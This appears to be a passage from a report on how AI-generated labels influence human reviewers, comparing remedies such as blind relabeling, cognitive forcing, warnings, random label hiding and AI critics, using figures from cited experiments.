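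The best recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had done so in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions.

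About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, much like label review. Researchers approved 99.6% of them, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions prohibiting AI. The actual rate of AI assistance could be higher than 1%, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the study did not cover. The rate across Prolific could be lower, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, and label review often involves long sessions.

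Under the copying model, the harm depends on how often reviewers take the machine's answer from a chatbot. If the machine is right 80% of the time and an independent reviewer is right 85% of the time, they agree on 71% of items. Copying on 1% of items barely changes that figure, but copying on 80% raises it to 94%.

Even with an average of 1%, a developer with five reviewers has a problem if one of them asks a chatbot about everything. This is also hard to detect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI-generated ones, most often from the writing style or from unusually fast work. A reviewer who only clicks a label leaves no writing style to check. The developer could include items that the labeler and popular chatbots are known to get wrong, and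 look for a reviewer who makes the same mistakes.

### Noise and cost

Independent labels contain many human errors. Lyberg reports cases in which the same coder changed more than 10% of the codes when given the same material again. In *WhoSaidIt*, the original annotators had often found only about half of the examples that the revised labels placed in a category, although they probably look worse than they were because disputed items were chosen deliberately.

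*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 breast screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second readers increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but nearly nine in ten of their extra recalls were false alarms.

People find it hard to sum up a long answer in a single grade, so *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes that experts instead list the information a good answer needs, and that a model then look for it in the answers. For the Suez Canal question, an expert would write down "opened in 1869" before any machine had graded anything. The model could still make mistakes, but people can check what it found much more easily than they can check an overall grade.

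Blind relabeling also takes more work per item. Harris's office reduced the work by having two people code each record and calling in a third only when they disagreed, which was nearly as accurate as having three people code every record. Together with smaller samples, this cut the staff needed by 75%. But the smaller samples also raised the chance that a batch with 10% of its codes wrong would pass, from almost zero to 30%.

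Whether a small blind sample is better than a large approved one depends on how many errors reviewers miss when they see the label. The table below uses invented figures for a batch in which 10% of labels are wrong. Approving or flagging a displayed label takes 20 seconds, and labeling an item blind takes 60. An adjudicator, who is always right, takes 120 seconds to settle a dispute. Reviewers who see the label catch 40% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct labels. Blind reviewers are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of each other and of the machine's. Each design takes about 17 hours.

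| | Items checked | Reported error rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or flag displayed labels | 3,000 | 5.8% | 5.0–6.6% |
| One blind label per item | 740 | 9.0% | 6.9–11.1% |
| Two blind labels per item | 400 | 9.9% | 7.0–12.8% |

The large sample gives the most precise figure, but it is also the only one whose interval excludes the true rate. Checking more labels in the same way would narrow the interval around 5.8%. If an adjudicator examined the flags, the figure would fall to 4%, because the adjudicator would remove the false flags but would not find the missed errors.

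A second blind label catches nearly all the errors that one reviewer misses, but it almost halves the number of items labeled. In this example, the two blind designs perform about equally well. If the adjudicator decided 5% of disputes wrongly, the two-label design would yield 10.3% instead of 9.9%.

The assumption of independent mistakes matters far more. Suppose three in ten of the machine's errors come from misreading the guidelines in a way that every reviewer does too. No one disputes those labels, so they never reach the adjudicator, and the design with two blind labels gives an estimate of about 7%.

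## What helps when reviewers must see the machine's label?

Blind relabeling is not always practical. If a machine has marked topics throughout a two-hour interview, a reviewer who can't see the marks has to read and mark the whole interview again. If the machine's output is a long plan or draft, hiding it leaves nothing to review. Some reviewers are there to improve the labels rather than measure them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, note that organizations may introduce AI to get more decisions in less time, limit fatigue or save on staff, even where people alone would decide better.

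Developers can still try to weaken the label's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. By that standard, a higher catch rate alone is not enough. Suppose a remedy raises the catch rate from 40% to 50% and the false-flag rate from 2% to 12%. Reviewers now reject ten more of every hundred incorrect labels, but also ten more of every hundred correct ones. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 50 errors, they catch five more errors and raise 95 more false flags.

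### Waiting or answering before the label appears

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it overlooked the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

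Some people saw the suggestion immediately. With forcing, people had to either wait 30 seconds for it, answer first and then revise, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the key ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the key ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

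Forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 36% to 52%, although about half of those who rejected one then picked another wrong ingredient. The overall figures imply that people also rejected more of the correct suggestions, about 33% instead of 28%. So they became somewhat better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, but also more inclined to reject suggestions in general. Overall accuracy hardly changed because correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. With the same changes, reviewers of 1,000 labels containing 50 errors would catch eight more errors and wrongly flag nearly 50 more correct labels.

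The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so an auditor may as well choose answering first, which also yields a blind answer.

People found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, which was true of the complete answer, including the choice of the best replacement. But forcing helped both groups about equally to notice what the AI had missed, and label review depends more on that. When the AI had overlooked the key ingredient, people who enjoy thinking hard found it 21 points more often with forcing, and the rest 17 points more often.

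A later experiment had a less encouraging result. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw its answer from the start. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The rates below are derived from the paper's figures.

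| | Wrong AI answers caught | Right AI answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers, before any advice | 74% | 11% |
| Final answers, after seeing disagreements | 62% | 4% |
| AI's answer visible from the start | 72% | 6% |

Showing people only the disagreements reduced both rates, so they accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had made the same mistake, so no disagreement appeared to prompt a second look. In other cases, people abandoned a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. Each person saw only about three wrong AI answers per condition, so the catch rates are imprecise.

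In another of the experiments, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer and did so for 27% of the pairs. They followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

Reviewers of longer documents can be required to answer questions about them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained an inserted error, such as a missing step. Some people had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

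People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that asking about assumptions works better than asking no questions. The questions about assumptions did not appear to make people object more to good plans. People rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a design based on reviewers' preferences.

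Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

### Warning reviewers that the machine makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add, and Vicente and Matute tested its effect in three experiments. People played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark or more light cells. Each of the first 60 images came with a label from a simulated AI. The label was wrong for ten images, all with the same 60–40 mixture of colours. People then judged 25 more images without labels.

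In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The last experiment added a group that received the warning but never saw an AI label.

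The table shows how often people misjudged images containing the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment and message | With the AI's wrong labels | Afterwards, without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
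| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, never any AI labels | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasizing the error rate over the accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The group told "20% wrong" differed significantly only from the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the labeled images.

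The general warning helped in the second experiment but barely helped in the third while the labels were visible. In the two experiments combined, people misjudged about 24% of the wrongly labeled images with the warning and 32% without it. Even warned people did far worse than people who saw no labels.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the unlabeled images in the third experiment that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence, since only the unwarned people still did significantly worse than the group that never saw labels. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

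In the first experiment, the messages did not noticeably increase mistakes on correctly labeled images, so the error rate was lower because people caught more wrong labels, not because they rejected more labels overall. The task made this easy, because anyone who looked carefully could usually recognize a correct label. On harder items, a warning may cause more false flags. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people followed an AI less when the researchers implied that its accuracy was low, even though its accuracy had not changed.

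Many reviewers already know the information in the warning. In the first experiment, people who had not received an accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, and still followed many of its wrong labels. Reviewers who know the error rate still have to work out which labels are wrong.

Permanent notices seem even less promising. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated a disclaimer at the top of an AI answer as no more influential than no disclaimer, and some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), pop-up warnings that 669 writers had to acknowledge did not reliably change how often the writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

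Users surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague notices such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific instructions to verify the results. This preference doesn't show that specific instructions improve checking, but an instruction such as "look up every date" at least tells the reviewer what to do.

### Making approval as much work as rejection

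Approving a label usually takes less work than rejecting it. Beck and colleagues compare this to a problem in surveys, where people learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. In their study, requiring reviewers to type in a correction made them flag fewer figures, both right and wrong. Removing that requirement would therefore mostly make reviewers object more readily, not recognize errors better.

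Making approval take more work might help more. For the Suez Canal question, reviewers could be required to paste in a sentence from a reference work that gives the opening date, whether or not they accept the label. This would force them to look at evidence that could contradict the label. Beck and colleagues did not test this, so its effect on the catch rate is a guess. The extra work has to be something reviewers can't copy from the screen. When Holstein and colleagues paid people to open an answer form, many entered the AI's answer.

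Requiring reviewers to justify every approval with evidence adds considerable time because most labels are right. If approving a label takes 20 seconds and finding evidence takes another 20, the requirement nearly doubles the time needed for a batch with few errors. A developer could limit the requirement to labels where an error would be serious.

### Showing the label without the rationale

Removing the machine's rationale saves reviewers reading time and takes away text that could persuade them to accept the label. The best test comes from fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, where Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of an AI system's output. All the raters judged sentences on which the system had low confidence.

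Raters who saw the system's label and reasoning judged up to 86% of sentences correctly when the system was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the system was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, as did raters who saw the label with a confidence score. Raters who saw only the label also did worse on those sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

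Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to raise the catch rate, but raters lose some of the help the reasoning gives them when the label is correct. Showing only search results and quotations, as described earlier, avoided this trade-off, but it also hides the label.

Even a label alone can mislead reviewers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made decisions about tutoring with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often. Danry and colleagues likewise found that when people saw false verdicts on news headlines, most of the influence came from the verdict itself.

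### Hiding the label on a random share of items

Another approach is to measure the label's influence during the review. The tool hides the label on a random sample of items, perhaps a tenth, and the reviewer labels those from scratch. The difference in how often the reviewer agrees with the machine on shown and hidden items measures how much the labels sway the reviewer. The sample has to be random because if the tool hid only low-confidence labels, the hidden items would also be harder, and the difference would partly reflect their difficulty.

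In the copying model from the discussion of audit figures, the share of labels that the reviewer copies is

(agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement when hidden).

If a reviewer agrees with the machine on 85.5% of items when its label is shown and 71% when it is hidden, the gap is 14.5 points, which is half of the 29% disagreement rate on hidden items. With 100 hidden items out of 1,000, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 24 points. With 500 out of 5,000, it runs from about 10 to 19. The estimate is therefore more useful for a team or a long project than for one reviewer's work over a single morning.

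Hiding the label on a tenth of items also adds little reviewing time. If an item takes 20 seconds with the label shown and 60 with it hidden, the average rises from 20 to 24 seconds. The items with hidden labels double as a small blind audit of the whole batch.

The gap does not show whether the labels made the answers better or worse, because that can only be judged against known answers. It can also understate the labels' effect, because people may learn the machine's pattern of labelling and apply it when its label is hidden. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, unwarned people misjudged 35% of the critical images while wrong labels were shown and 24% after the labels were removed. A developer who compared only these figures would estimate the effect of the labels at 11 points. But people who had never seen a label misjudged only 4–6%, so the real effect was about 30 points.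 To detect such an underestimate, the developer needs a few reviewers who never see the machine's labels.

Randomly hiding labels does little by itself to raise the catch rate, since the reviewer still sees nine labels in ten. In the copying model with the same reviewer, the catch rate would rise from 42.5% to about 47% and the false-flag rate from 7.5% to about 8%. Random hiding mainly helps the developer check whether other remedies are working.

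### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in an answer or label and leaves the decision to a person. Unlike a rationale, which supports the label, a critique gives the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people wrote misleading answers and noted the flaw they had put in each. Other people then looked for flaws, and found the intended one 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% without them. The people who wrote the misleading answers judged about the same share of all objections to be valid in both cases (71% and 73%), so the extra detections did not come from objecting indiscriminately. But this check covered only misleading answers, so it does not show how often critiques would turn people against good ones.

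Reviewers can also use critics to choose which answers to review again. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes running OpenAI's CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. This saves effort because nobody has to reread the other answers. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

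With a critic, the reviewer depends on a second machine. Suppose a reviewer without a critic catches 40% of errors. A critic flags 70% of the errors, and the reviewer confirms 90% of those. The reviewer assumes the unflagged labels are safer and catches only 20% of the remaining errors. The overall catch rate rises to 69%, but for a kind of error that the critic always misses, it falls from 40% to 20%. If the critic shares the labeler's weaknesses, the errors it misses may be the ones that matter most.

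A critic model from another developer is less likely to share the labelling model's errors. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses models to pick out doubtful labels for human review, found that criticism from a different model worked better than self-criticism, perhaps because models favour their own output. But a critic can also raise false objections, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater might always defer to a persuasive critique. A developer should therefore plant test items among the labels under review, including correct labels with plausible but mistaken critiques and wrong labels that the critic missed.

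### Comparing the designs

Developers can combine several of these designs. For example, a tool could leave out the rationale, hide a tenth of the labels, and show a critique only after saving the reviewer's decision. The table gives rough estimates of the effort each design takes compared with approving or correcting a displayed label.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What it measures | Main weakness | Relative cost |
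| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or correct | Label, often with rationale | Flag rate | Label sways the answer | Baseline |
| Delay | Label after a wait | Flag rate | Reviewer may wait without thinking | Somewhat higher |
| Answer first | Item, then label | Blind disagreement, if the tool saves first answers | Shared errors prompt no second look | High |
| Warning | Label and notice | Flag rate | Small, uneven effect | Almost none |
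| Equal effort | Label, with evidence required either way | Flag rate and quality of evidence | Little tested | High |
| No rationale | Label only | Flag rate | Label still sways the answer | None, or a saving |
| Random hiding | Label on most items | Influence of the label | Reviewer may learn the machine's habits | Slightly higher |
| AI critic | Label and possible errors | Flag rate with the critic's help | Errors that both models miss | Moderate |
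| Planted errors | Labels, some known to be wrong | Catch rate | Real errors may be harder | Moderate |
| Blind relabeling | Item only | Blind disagreement | Shared errors | High |
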